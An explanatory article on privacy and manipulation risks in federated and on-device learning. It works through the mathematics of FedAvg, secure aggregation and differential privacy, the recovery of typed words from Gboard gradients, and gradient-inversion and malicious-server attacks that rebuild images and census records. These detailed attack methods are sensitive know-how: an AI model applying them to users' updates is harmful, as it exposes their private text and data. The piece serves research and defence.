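# On-device learning: how it leaks private data and how it can be manipulated

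## How devices train models, and who can interfere

On-device learning means training or adjusting a machine-learning model on the machine that already holds the data, such as a phone or a hospital's computer, instead of first collecting the data in a data centre. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called parameters. Training gradually changes the parameters so that the model makes fewer errors on example data. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of very different sizes: Google and Apple have trained keyboard suggestions on their customers' phones, and groups of hospitals and of banks have trained models on medical records and payment data.

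Some devices learn alone, from one user or one stream of inputs. Others combine what they learn, usually through federated learning, in which many devices or organisations, called clients, train one shared model. A server sends the model to the clients, which keep their data and return only what they compute from it. The server then combines the results. In this literature, "the server" also means whoever controls that machine. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm.

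### One round of federated learning

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks a training round into five steps. The server picks some clients from those currently eligible. To be eligible, a phone typically has to be idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen clients download the current parameters and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data to compute a model update, which is a change to the parameters. The server then combines the updates and applies the result to the shared model. The next round starts with a new selection. Users never see suggestions from the half-trained models, because the company tests the finished model first and then releases it in stages.

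The combining step is a weighted average. Suppose client k holds nₖ training examples, all the participating clients together hold n, and wₖ is the list of parameters that client k has reached after training. The new shared model is then

w(new) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

so that a client with three times as much data has three times the weight.

Suppose a model has one parameter, currently set to 3, and two clients train it. Client A holds 30 examples, which a value of 7 would fit best, and client B holds 10, which a value of 1 would fit best. Each client computes a gradient, which lists how the error changes with each parameter. Here the gradient is a single number, the current value minus the best one, so it is −4 for A and 2 for B. Each client multiplies its gradient by the learning rate, here one half, and subtracts the result from the parameter. A goes from 3 to 5 and B from 3 to 2. The server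 then averages these values, weighting each client by its share of the 40 examples, and the new shared value is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.25.

In that example each client took one step, which is equivalent to sending the server a single gradient. McMahan and colleagues call this FedSGD. In their other variant, FedAvg, a client may take several steps before it reports. After a second step A is at 6 and B is at 1.5, so A reports a total change of +3 and B reports −1.5. The average is now 4.875, closer to 5.5, the value that best fits all 40 examples together.

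The extra steps reduce traffic. Phones upload slowly but can quickly process the small amount of data each one holds. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, FedAvg cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Whether averaging whole models works can depend on where they start. The same researchers trained pairs of networks to read handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 images. The average was useless when the two started from different random parameters, but did better on the full data than either network alone when they started from the same ones. Every round of FedAvg starts from a common model, so it resembles the second case, although averaging neural networks can still give arbitrarily bad results in general.

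The choice between the two variants also affects what an observer can learn. In FedSGD, the client computes a gradient directly from its data at parameters the server knows. When the client takes several local steps instead, the server sees only the client's starting and final parameters. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *The Federation Strikes Back*, consider the hidden intermediate steps helpful to privacy. An update can never contain more information about a client than the client's data does, and it normally contains much less, but Avent and colleagues state that the basic method has no formal guarantee of privacy.

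### Phones and consortia

The same algorithm runs in two settings that have little else in common. In the "cross-device" setting, the clients are phones or household gadgets. Avent and colleagues estimate that the population is between a million and ten billion devices, that a single round uses 50 to 5,000 of them, and that training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. Google exceeded that per-round range when it trained a Japanese model for its Gboard keyboard with 6,500 phones a round, according to Daly and colleagues. At least one in twenty phones drops out of a typical round, because its owner unplugs it or leaves the wi-fi network, and most phones take part in a given training task only once.

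Consortia (the "cross-silo" setting) are small. In *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) put the usual size at up to a hundred organisations, and Zhao and colleagues put the number in a single round at five to ten. The members know who the others are, their computers are almost always available, and each can take part in every round.

*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes two such groups in the United States. In one, three national security laboratories, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, continued training Llama language models with up to 70 billion parameters, first on public scientific papers. They later used the same system to train on proprietary data spread across the three sites. In the other, four supercomputers jointly adapted a 7-billion-parameter model to chemistry tasks, with each site covering a different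 branch of chemistry. Over eight rounds, the shared model's test loss, a measure of its error on unseen examples, fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and the shared model consistently did better than the one each site trained alone.

A single malicious participant can do more in a small group than in a large one. One phone among thousands has little weight in the average and may contribute only once. If eight hospitals hold equal amounts of data, each has an eighth of the weight in every round, and its staff can watch the shared model develop throughout training. The party that needs protection may also differ. With phones it is a person, but in a consortium, as Kotevska and colleagues point out, it is often an institution.

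### Learning on a single device

A device can also learn without a server. The most familiar form is personalisation, in which the manufacturer ships a general model and the device continues to train it on what its owner types, says or corrects. The adjusted parameters stay on the device. They fit the owner better than the general model did, and for the same reason they carry traces of the owner's habits.

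Retraining every parameter of a language model is too much work for most phones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids this by freezing the model and training a small add-on called an adapter. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA keeps such a matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, their product has the same shape as W, but together they hold only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins.

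The finished adapter is a small file that a device can store, swap for another or send elsewhere. This makes LoRA attractive for federated learning too, since exchanging full parameters is impractical for the largest models. LoRA saves memory and traffic but is not designed to protect data, so an adapter trained on private data needs the same care as any other model update.

Test-time adaptation is the other form of purely local learning. A deployed model adjusts itself using the unlabelled inputs it receives while in use. For example, a camera system trained on clear days might have to adapt to fog. The foggy images have no labels, so the method needs a substitute for them. One common technique measures the average and spread of the signals inside the network over the latest batch of images, then rescales those signals to match what the later layers received in training. Another takes a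 gradient step that makes the model's predictions on the batch more confident, on the assumption that confident predictions are more often correct. Both techniques let some inputs affect how the model treats others, which gives whoever supplies the inputs some control over the model.

### Where an attacker can stand

Attackers may want to read private data or alter the model. The most ambitious attacks on private data reconstruct the training data itself. Membership inference only tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data, but this can still be harmful. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with one disease, knowing that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

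Poisoning is an attack that alters a model through its training. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the parameters, for instance by sending a crafted update to a federated server. The attacker may want the model to fail broadly, or may plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

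What anyone can achieve depends on where they stand.

| Position | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Each client's update, unless a protection hides it; every version of the shared model | Nothing outside the agreed protocol |
| Malicious server | The same | The model and program that clients receive, the choice of clients, the way updates combine |
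| Participating client | The shared model in each round it joins | Its own training data and its own update |
| Outsider who controls inputs | The model's answers, at most | The messages, images or documents from which the model learns |
| Someone who holds the device | With full access, the stored data, the local model and its adapters | Everything on that device, including what it sends as a client |
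| Recipient of the finished model | Its answers, and in some cases its parameters | Their own copy and the inputs they give it |

An "honest-but-curious" party follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it sees. It may be a whole company or one prying employee at an otherwise careful company. A malicious server breaks the protocol. Zhao and colleagues stress that the server controls each participant's view of the shared parameters, so a malicious one can send a client parameters that no honest training would produce, chosen to make the client's reply more revealing. How seriously to take this threat depends partly on who runs the server. Avent and colleagues consider an operator that could cheat but would very likely be caught, putting its reputation and legal position at risk. That assumption would be reasonable for a large company whose software outsiders inspect, but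 it is weaker for a server that nobody else can check.

A client can compare successive versions of the shared model to find the combined contribution of everyone in the round, although it never receives the other clients' individual updates. In a consortium of three, a member that subtracts its own contribution is left with the weighted sum of the other two members' updates.

An outsider who controls inputs doesn't need any role in the training protocol. For example, an assistant that learns from incoming e-mail learns from whatever strangers write. Crafted inputs are an old problem for ordinary models too, but they cause only a wrong answer and leave the model unchanged. When a model keeps learning, they can change the model and so affect its later answers.

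The attacker may be a thief, an intruder using malicious software, or the device's owner. Avent and colleagues count anyone with root access, meaning full administrative control, as a potential attacker, whether they have it by design or by breaking in. An owner with root access can feed the training program false data or replace its output, so designers of a system open to the public's phones have to plan for some malicious clients.

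The finished model reaches the largest group, possibly hundreds of millions of phones. On an uncompromised phone, a user can only submit inputs and read the answers, but someone who has fully compromised the phone can read the model's parameters. An attacker can also hold several of these positions at once. In federated learning, the combination to worry about is a server operator who also controls some of the clients.

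### What each protection is for

Secure aggregation protects against a curious server with a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of many updates but no single one. In the two-client example, the server needs the sum of the clients' changes, each weighted by that client's number of examples: 30 × 3 = 90 from A and 10 × (−1.5) = −15 from B. It divides the sum, 75, by 40 and adds the result to the old value of 3 to get 4.875. Before sending anything, A and B secretly agree on a random number, say 200. A adds it and sends 290, B subtracts it and sends −215, and the sum is still 75. With more clients, every pair shares such a mask. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes the case of three clients, where each pair agrees on a random seed, a short number from which both can generate the same long mask. Real protocols do the arithmetic on a scale that wraps round like a clock face, so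 a masked number on its own looks random.

When a phone drops out, its partners' masks have nothing to cancel against. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), each client therefore splits its secrets into shares beforehand and sends them to the other clients. If a client drops out, the remaining clients give the server enough shares to rebuild that client's pairwise masks and remove them from the sum. But the client may only have been slow, and if its message arrives later, the server could remove the masks and read it. To prevent this, each client also adds a second, private mask. For each client, the server may ask the remaining clients for shares of either the pairwise masks or the private mask, and an honest client never reveals both.

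This protection depends on how many honest clients take part in the round. With two clients, A can subtract its own 90 from the total to get B's −15. A malicious server that fills a round with clients it controls can do the same to the one real participant. Secure aggregation also hides poisoned updates. It therefore conflicts with robust aggregation, a family of combining rules that try to limit the influence of malicious clients, because many of those rules compare individual updates. Avent and colleagues treat this tension between privacy and resistance to poisoning as a central open problem.

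Even a perfectly hidden sum may give someone away once the model that comes out of it is public. Differential privacy addresses this, and it is the main protection against other clients and against recipients of the finished model. It puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what comes out. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two collections of data that differ only in one client's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

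P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much one client's data can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a result that had a 10% chance without a client's data has at most a 27% chance with it.

*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) restates differential privacy as a limit on how well an observer can tell from a model whether a person took part in training, which is the goal of membership inference. If the observer accepts being wrong about 5% of those who did not take part, then with ε = 1 and δ = 0, no method can correctly identify more than 13.6% of those who did. At ε = 10, the same formula sets no useful limit.

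To meet the definition, training first shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size, which limits each client's contribution, and then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. Who adds the noise determines which attackers the guarantee covers. If the server adds it, the guarantee covers recipients of the model but not the server itself. If each client adds enough noise to protect itself, even the server learns little, but the combined noise reduces accuracy. Avent and colleagues mention a deployment of this kind at the social-media company Snap that involved up to a billion reports. As a compromise, each client can add a small share of the noise and use secure aggregation to hide everything except the sum. The size limit also helps against poisoning when the server can enforce it, because a crafted update then can't pull the average further than the largest permitted honest update could.

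A claim of differential privacy means little unless you know its numerical parameters and the unit of data it protects. Hiding everything one user contributed is a stronger guarantee than hiding a single message, since one user may contribute thousands of messages. NIST has published guidelines to help organisations judge such claims, for example a software vendor's assurance that nobody can be re-identified. Engineers often express the strength of the guarantee in another form, called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), where a single number ρ (rho) limits a standard measure of the distance between the results with and without one person's data. A smaller ρ means more privacy. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that zCDP is convenient in practice because the ρ values of successive releases add up, and the total converts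 into an upper bound in terms of ε and δ.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a processor that hides the data inside from the machine's operator and keeps the operator from interfering with the computation. Through a procedure called attestation, it can also prove to a distant device which program it is running, so a phone can check the server's program before it sends anything. Attestation only identifies the program, so somebody still has to read the code and confirm that it protects privacy. Running times and patterns of memory access can also leak information about the data. TEEs can also run on clients, where they let the server check that a participant ran the agreed training program. This makes crafted updates harder to send, but it does not stop a participant from training on false data.

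TEEs have begun to change what federated learning means. The 2019 definition by Avent and colleagues required raw data to stay with the client. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes a system in which devices upload encrypted data and the server trains on it inside a TEE. Supporters of this design emphasize the client's control over how the data is used, wherever the computation happens. But if the hardware fails, an intruder would find training examples, whereas the older design held only updates. For that reason, Avent and colleagues had advised against sending raw examples to a TEE.

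These protections were designed for joint training and do much less for a device that learns alone. Secure aggregation hides a client's update by combining it with updates from other clients, which a lone device doesn't have. User-level differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one person, so it would make a personalised model fit its user less well. A personal model relies mostly on the device's lock and encrypted storage to protect it from someone trying to get into the phone. Its protection against a stranger's crafted inputs depends on how its developers check inputs before the model trains on them.

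## Recovering typed words from Gboard's model updates

Google trains the next-word suggestions in its Gboard keyboard by federated learning. According to *Learn how Gboard gets better*, Google's help page for users, the company receives what the app learns but not the typed text. Suliman and Leith (2022), two researchers at Trinity College Dublin, showed in *Gradient Information From Google GBoard NWP LSTM Is Sufficient to Reconstruct Words* that an observer could work out most of the typed words from what the app learns. They extracted the next-word model from the app and recovered the words from its gradients. They later found a better way to rebuild sentences. The fullest account of the attack is Suliman's (2026) doctoral thesis, *A Study of Privacy Preservation in Machine Learning Systems*, which describes Gboard as it was in 2022. Google has since changed how it trains the app's models.

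The researchers copied the model from a phone they had root access to. The model's vocabulary has 9,502 entries, including a marker for the start of a sentence and a placeholder for any word not in the vocabulary. The phone's software could run the model but not train it, so the researchers rebuilt it in a standard machine-learning library and checked that both versions gave identical outputs.

### Why the output biases reveal the words

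At each position in a sentence, the network condenses the words so far into a list of 96 numbers, h. It then computes a score for every entry i in the vocabulary:

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

Here wᵢ is another list of 96 numbers, which represents entry i, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The last term, bᵢ, is a single number called the bias, which raises or lowers the score of entry i by the same amount in every context. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

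pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose the user's next word is entry y. Training measures the model's error as −log p(y), which is small if the model gave that word a high probability. In terms of the scores, the error is

−z(y) + log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Now raise bᵢ slightly. Only the score zᵢ changes, and it rises by the same amount. The second term then grows at the rate pᵢ. The first term falls at a rate of 1 if i is the word the user typed, and otherwise stays the same. The gradient for bᵢ at this position is therefore pᵢ − 1 for the typed word and pᵢ for every other word. Over a whole text, the gradient for bᵢ is

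(sum of the probabilities the model gave entry i) − (number of times the user typed entry i)

This is the word's expected number of occurrences under the model minus its actual number. For a word the user never typed, the actual number is zero, and the gradient is positive because softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. For a typed word, the gradient is usually negative because the model rarely assigns any particular word a high probability.

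A negative gradient therefore means that the user typed the word, but a typed word can also have a positive gradient. If the model gives "the" a probability of 5% at each of 30 positions, its predictions add up to 1.5 occurrences. If the user typed "the" once, the gradient is +0.5 and the attack misses the word. The missed words tend to be common ones, which reveal little.

Suliman works through the sentence "learning online is not so private", using a single training step with a learning rate of 0.001:

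| Word | Position in vocabulary | Gradient of its bias | Change in its bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| learning | 7437 | −0.995 | +0.000995 |
| online | 4904 | −0.994 | +0.000994 |
| is | 209 | −0.998 | +0.000998 |
| not | 1808 | −0.994 | +0.000994 |
| so | 26 | −0.997 | +0.000997 |
| private | 6314 | −0.995 | +0.000995 |

The other 9,496 entries all have positive gradients. The bias gradients add up to zero at every position, so the positive ones total about 5.97 and average 0.0006 each. The gradients of the six typed words therefore stand out by size as well as by sign.

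Training subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, so the bias of a typed word goes up. Suliman's table gives the six changes a minus sign, and Suliman instructs the attacker to look for biases that fell. Both contradict the update rule in the same chapter, because the minus signs belong to the gradient. The earlier paper by Suliman and Leith lists the gradients for a similar sentence, "this online learning is not so private", and those of the typed words range from −0.9997 for "learning" to −0.784 for "is". By the formula above, the model had given "is" a combined probability of about 22%. The list omits "this" because the model did not predict the first word of its input. In practice, a start marker comes before the first typed word, so the model predicts that word too and the attacker can recover it.

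The attack also works on FedAvg, where a phone takes several training steps before it sends an update. The gradient for an untyped word's bias is positive whatever the model's current parameters, so every plain gradient step lowers that bias. A bias that ends higher than it began must therefore belong to a typed word, no matter how many steps the phone took or how it divided its data into batches. Hiding the intermediate steps may protect other kinds of data, but it does little to conceal which words were typed.

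The biases are convenient for an attacker because they belong only to the model's output. The 2022 model used one table of word vectors for both input and output. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) explains that training such a model changes almost every row of the table, so the rows of typed words don't stand out. With separate tables, an update changes only the input table's rows for words in the text. Google had moved to separate tables by 2023, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Anyone who saw one phone's unprotected update to a model with separate tables could find the words without looking at the biases.

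### Putting the words in order

A list of typed words can be sensitive even without their order, since a surveillance agency could match it against a list of keywords. Recovering a message also requires the order of its words. In their first version, Suliman and Leith tried every possible order of the recovered words, computed the gradient each would produce, and kept the order whose gradient was closest to the real one. The number of possible orders grows from 24 for a four-word message to more than 3.6 million for a ten-word message.

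The second version uses the updated model itself. Training has tuned it to the user's sentences, so given the beginning of one, it tends to predict the rest. The attacker enters the start marker and one of the recovered words, then reads the model's probabilities for the next word. The attacker sets the probability of every word not on the recovered list to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and picks the most probable word. Repeating this step produces a complete sentence. The attacker then starts again from the next recovered word.

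This produces one candidate per recovered word, usually far more than the user typed. To find the real sentences, the attacker compares how surprising each candidate is to the model before and after the update. The measure is log-perplexity, which Suliman defines as the sum of −log p over the words of the sentence, where p is the probability the model gave each word after seeing those before it. If PP₀ is the value under the old model and PP₁ the value under the updated one, the candidate's score is

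(PP₀ − PP₁) / PP₀

For example, a candidate might have two words to predict. If the old model gave them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, PP₀ is 4.61 + 2.30 = 6.91. If the updated model gives them 0.1 and 0.5, PP₁ is 2.30 + 0.69 = 3.00, and the score is 0.57. A stock phrase that was already likely under the old model has a low perplexity both times, and it scores well only if training made it noticeably more likely. The attacker keeps as many top-ranked candidates as there were sentences in the user's data. A server can often estimate that number, because FedAvg weights each client by how much data it holds.

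A single training step barely changes the model, so the updated model's predictions reveal little about the user's text. The attacker can compensate by amplifying the change. If θ₀ and θ₁ are the old and updated parameters, the attacker queries a model with parameters θ₁ + s(θ₁ − θ₀), which the phone would have produced with a learning rate 1 + s times as large.

### How much the attack recovered

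The first experiments used tweets and text messages from public collections. Suliman and Leith combined between 1 and 48 messages in a gradient and measured the share of words the attack recovered, after running a spell checker so that misspelled words would match the vocabulary. For four-word text messages, the attack recovered 98.5% of words with one message and 91.8% with 48. For eight-word messages, the share fell from 97.7% to 85.8%. The paper describes accuracy as unchanged by batch size, which slightly overstates the result, but mixing 48 messages together clearly offers weak protection. The decline is consistent with the formula, because the model predicts common words more often when there is more text.

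When the attack was run on one four-word message at a time, trying every word order recovered the exact sequence for 78.7% of the text messages and 54.2% of the tweets. The rate was lower for tweets because they contain many usernames, links and hashtags, which all become the same unknown-word marker.

For the second version, Suliman trained the extracted model on sets of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 four-word sentences from a corpus of American text messages. Google had trained the model on sentences that averaged about four words. The simulated phone processed its data either all at once or in batches of 32, for up to 1,000 passes through the whole set, called epochs. Suliman measured word recovery with the F1 score, which combines the share of recovered words that the user really typed with the share of typed words that the attack recovered. The score stayed high throughout and changed little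 with the size of the set, the batches or the number of epochs. It could not reach its maximum of 1 because some words were not in the vocabulary.

Sentence recovery depended much more on the training than word recovery did. Reconstructed sentences were scored with a version of the Levenshtein ratio, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with every word that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the sentence. For example, "how hello are you" scores 76 against "hello how are you". The reconstructions improved as the number of epochs rose from 50 to 100 and then to 1,000, because a model trained on the same few sentences hundreds of times has nearly memorised them. After a single training step, multiplying the change in the model sometimes still gave good sentences.

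A real phone is unlikely to train for close to 1,000 epochs. In the Gboard procedure that Xu and colleagues published in 2023, a phone goes through its data once per round. The evidence is therefore stronger for recovering words, which takes only one step, than for recovering whole sentences.

### Adding noise

Suliman also tested whether adding random noise on the phone would stop the attack. In one version, the phone adds noise to the gradient at every training step. At a standard deviation of 0.001 or more, the F1 score dropped significantly because the noise flipped the sign of the values for many untyped words. With 256 sentences and 1,000 epochs, the attack returned about 600 words, but the user had typed only about 300 of them. The typed words had larger values, so discarding words below a cut-off raised the score again, nearly to the noise-free result even with noise of 0.1. The phone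 multiplies the noise by the small learning rate, and over many steps the random errors partly cancel while the contributions of typed words accumulate.

In the other version, the phone adds noise once, to the finished parameters. This is a better defence. After a single training step, the attack still did well with noise of 0.0001, about a tenth of the change that one typed word causes in its bias. After longer training, the attack failed with noise of 0.01 and above, even with the cut-off. Noise of 0.1 also ruined the reconstructed sentences.

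Suliman concludes that differential privacy is not an effective countermeasure, because enough noise to stop the attack also ruins the model. The experiments do not quite establish this. They added noise without first limiting the size of the update, so they tested noise levels rather than a stated differential privacy guarantee. Noise that ruins one phone's model also need not ruin the shared model, because averaging over 6,500 phones shrinks independent noise about eightyfold. Suliman accepts elsewhere in the thesis that a large number of clients can offset the damage. The phones would then depend on the server to include enough real clients in the average.

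### How far this reaches the real keyboard

The thesis states that federated learning "is not private" for next-word prediction. This is well supported for the contents of a single phone's update, since the derivation is short and the experiments used the model Google had shipped. The evidence does not show what happened to Gboard's users, because the researchers simulated the updates on public text and did not intercept real ones.

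The attacker also needs both the shared model and a single user's update, which in practice requires access to the server. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023), a general white paper on the keyboard's privacy practices, gives Google's stated policy that its service did not log individual updates or grant access to them. The attack's findings are compatible with this policy, but a phone had no way to check that Google followed it. The paper also acknowledges that individual updates may carry sensitive information.

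Secure aggregation would have prevented an honest-but-curious server from seeing individual updates, but according to Suliman, Gboard did not yet use it as of 2022. Google launched its first Gboard language model trained with secure aggregation in June 2023.

Summing the updates from many phones hides who typed which words, but not necessarily the words themselves. The phones' bias gradients add up, so the same rule applies to the group. In simulations reported in *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning* (Suliman, Leith and Halimi, 2023), combining updates gave no extra protection against word recovery when the model had output biases. Without the biases, the attack grew weaker as more clients joined. But a list of recovered words becomes less useful as the group grows. If 6,500 phones each contribute 100 words, a rare word that one person typed once shows up only if the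 model gave it an average probability below 1 in 650,000. The server would mostly learn which words the whole group uses more often than the model predicted.

Recovered words do more harm when they can be linked to a person. Suliman and colleagues monitored the traffic of their own Android phone and found that Gboard sent a persistent device identifier with its reports about training rounds. Other Google services link this identifier to the user's account. This would let Google tell which device took part in a round, though it does not show that anyone matched updates to people. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, say the service's operating logs contain no persistent device identifiers.

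The researchers themselves have pointed out limits to the attack. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman, 2022), a poster for a workshop at Google, notes that unusual names and slang come out as the unknown-word marker, so the vocabulary in effect redacts the text. Predicting characters instead of whole words would probably also make the attack much harder. These limits bear on the broader argument by Suliman and colleagues that, if users have to trust the server anyway, federated learning adds little to sending it the raw text for training and immediate deletion. Raw text would include the names, most of the passwords and the exact word order, so a curious employee or an intruder would learn more from it than from an update. But people can write a good deal that they would not want their keyboard's maker to read using only an ordinary vocabulary of 9,502 words.

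## Rebuilding photographs from gradients

An attacker recovering typed text from a gradient only has to find out which of the 9,502 entries in the keyboard's vocabulary the text contains. A photograph has no fixed vocabulary, so the attacker has to recover every brightness value, and even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them.

Researchers rebuild photographs from gradients in two ways. Optimisation attacks start from a guessed image and adjust it until its gradient matches the one the client sent. Analytic attacks use algebra to solve for the image directly. They can recover an exact copy, but only on networks with a suitable structure. Much of the dispute about gradient inversion is about how many real networks have that structure.

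### Guessing an image until its gradient fits

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the optimisation attack in 2019, in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The server has the model's parameters, because it sent them out, and it has g*, the gradient the device sent back. The server starts with a dummy image of random noise and computes the gradient that image would produce. It then adjusts every pixel slightly to bring this gradient closer to g*, and repeats the process. One attack can take about 10,000 such adjustments.

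The first demonstrations used small, shallow networks. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues attacked larger images and deeper networks by minimising

1 − cos(g(x), g*) + λ × TV(x)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the dummy image x. The cosine equals 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction, which makes the first term zero. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It penalises speckled images, which look unlike natural photographs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) observes that later attacks have kept this basic objective and mainly changed what else the attacker knows or controls.

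The attacker often knows an image's label, such as "cat" or "lorry", because the label is usually easy to work out from the gradient if the images in the batch (the set of examples behind the gradient) all have different labels.

A matching gradient does not prove that the reconstructed image is right, since other images may match equally well. A failed search is just as hard to interpret, because the gradient may not contain enough information or the search may have got stuck. This also makes it hard to show that a model is safe, since a weak attack fails on vulnerable models too.

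### Solving for the image directly

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every pixel. Neuron j multiplies the pixels x by its weights wⱼ, adds up the results and then adds its bias bⱼ:

zⱼ = wⱼ · x + bⱼ

In many networks, the neuron outputs zⱼ if zⱼ is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. Let cⱼ be the rate at which the model's error changes with zⱼ. The attacker does not know cⱼ, which depends on the label and the rest of the network. If the neuron outputs zero, cⱼ is zero.

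Raising the bias slightly raises zⱼ by the same amount. Raising one of the weights raises zⱼ by that amount times the pixel it multiplies. The gradients are therefore

for the weights: cⱼ × x

for the bias: cⱼ

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels the unknown cⱼ and leaves the image x.

For example, if an image has two pixels with brightness 0.2 and 0.8, and cⱼ is −0.3, the client sends gradients of −0.06 and −0.24 for the two weights and −0.3 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives exactly 0.2 and 0.8, without any search. Every neuron with a non-zero bias gradient gives the same answer.

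This fails when a second image activates the same neuron, because the client sends only the combined gradient. Suppose the second image is (0.6, 0.4), with a cⱼ of −0.1. The totals are then −0.12 and −0.28 for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. Dividing the weight totals by the bias total gives (0.3, 0.7), a blend of three parts of the first image and one part of the second. If the second cⱼ were +0.2 instead, the result would be (−0.6, 1.6), which are not possible brightness values.

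Another neuron may separate the two images. One with weights (−1, 1) and a bias of 0 has a z of 0.6 for the first image and −0.2 for the second, so it is off for the second. Its gradients come from the first image alone, and dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradient gives (0.2, 0.8). The attacker can run this image through a copy of the model and compute that it contributed −0.06, −0.24 and −0.3 to the first neuron's gradients. Subtracting these from the totals leaves −0.06, −0.04 and −0.1, and dividing again gives (0.6, 0.4), the second image. This procedure is called peeling.

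Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, applied peeling to whole batches of images. They adapted the method from Luby transform codes, which rebuild a message by finding a check bit that depends on only one unknown bit, then subtracting that bit from the other checks that include it. Here, the images correspond to the message bits and the neurons to the check bits.

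To subtract an image, the attacker needs its label. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi try every possible label and keep the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient. No label does this for a blend, so the attacker can also use the test to tell which results are genuine without seeing the originals.

Attacks that recover only the images isolated from the start miss any image that lies in the middle of the others. Each neuron divides the space of possible images with a flat boundary, and no flat boundary can separate such an image from the rest. In an earlier attack by Boenisch and colleagues, a server that had rigged the weights of 1,000 neurons still recovered only about half of a batch of 100 images. Peeling removes the outer images first, which exposes the ones behind them.

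Peeling can start only if a neuron responds to exactly one image in the batch. If each neuron had an independent 50% chance of responding to each image, the chance that a given neuron would respond to exactly one image in a batch of 100 would be about 1 in 10²⁸. But some real neurons respond to nearly every image, and others only to unusual ones, such as very dark images. In one run on a batch of 256, peeling removed 17 images in the first pass, then 18, 13, 10 and 3, before stalling at a total of 61. The unusual images tended to be removed first, so a photograph that looks unlike the rest of its batch is the most exposed.

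### When the server rigs the model

A malicious server can choose weights and biases that make isolation more likely, while an honest-but-curious one has to use the neurons that training produced. For example, a malicious server can make neurons so hard to activate that few examples activate them. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested an attack in which the server tunes the biases on a sample of similar data, so that the number of examples activating each neuron suits peeling. On records from smartphone motion sensors, the passive attack recovered 47.5% of a batch of 128. With tuned biases, the attack recovered every record, even from batches of 512.

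*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attack that needs no sample data, only the range of possible values for each input. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. The weights turn each record into a single score, and each neuron's bias sets the score at which it switches on.

Suppose three records score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and two neurons switch on above 0.4 and 0.7. The first neuron responds to the records at 0.5 and 0.9, and the second only to the record at 0.9. The difference between their gradients comes only from the record at 0.5, and dividing the weight part of that difference by the bias part gives the record. This works only if the record at 0.9 cancels exactly, so the server sets the later layers to keep their neurons from ever switching between on and off. Each first-layer neuron then affects the output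 by a fixed amount that the server knows and can correct for.

The server does not know the scores in advance, so it searches over several rounds, dividing each occupied interval into smaller ones. To find out whether an interval holds one record or several, it randomly changes the output weights between rounds, which changes how strongly each record contributes. A lone record still produces a multiple of itself, but two records in the same interval blend in new proportions, so the new blend is not a multiple of the old one. If the old result for an interval is a combination of the new results from its parts, each part holds at most one record. Diana and colleagues prove that this test is correct with probability 1, as long as no record in the interval is a weighted sum of the others and some technical conditions hold.

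This certainty is especially useful for tables of figures, because a false row of census data looks much like a true one, whereas a badly reconstructed face is visibly wrong. The attack recovered all 2,048 Californian census records held by a client within 11 rounds and returned no false ones. The group's previous attack took 20 rounds even with ideal settings. After four rounds, it had returned nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell them apart.

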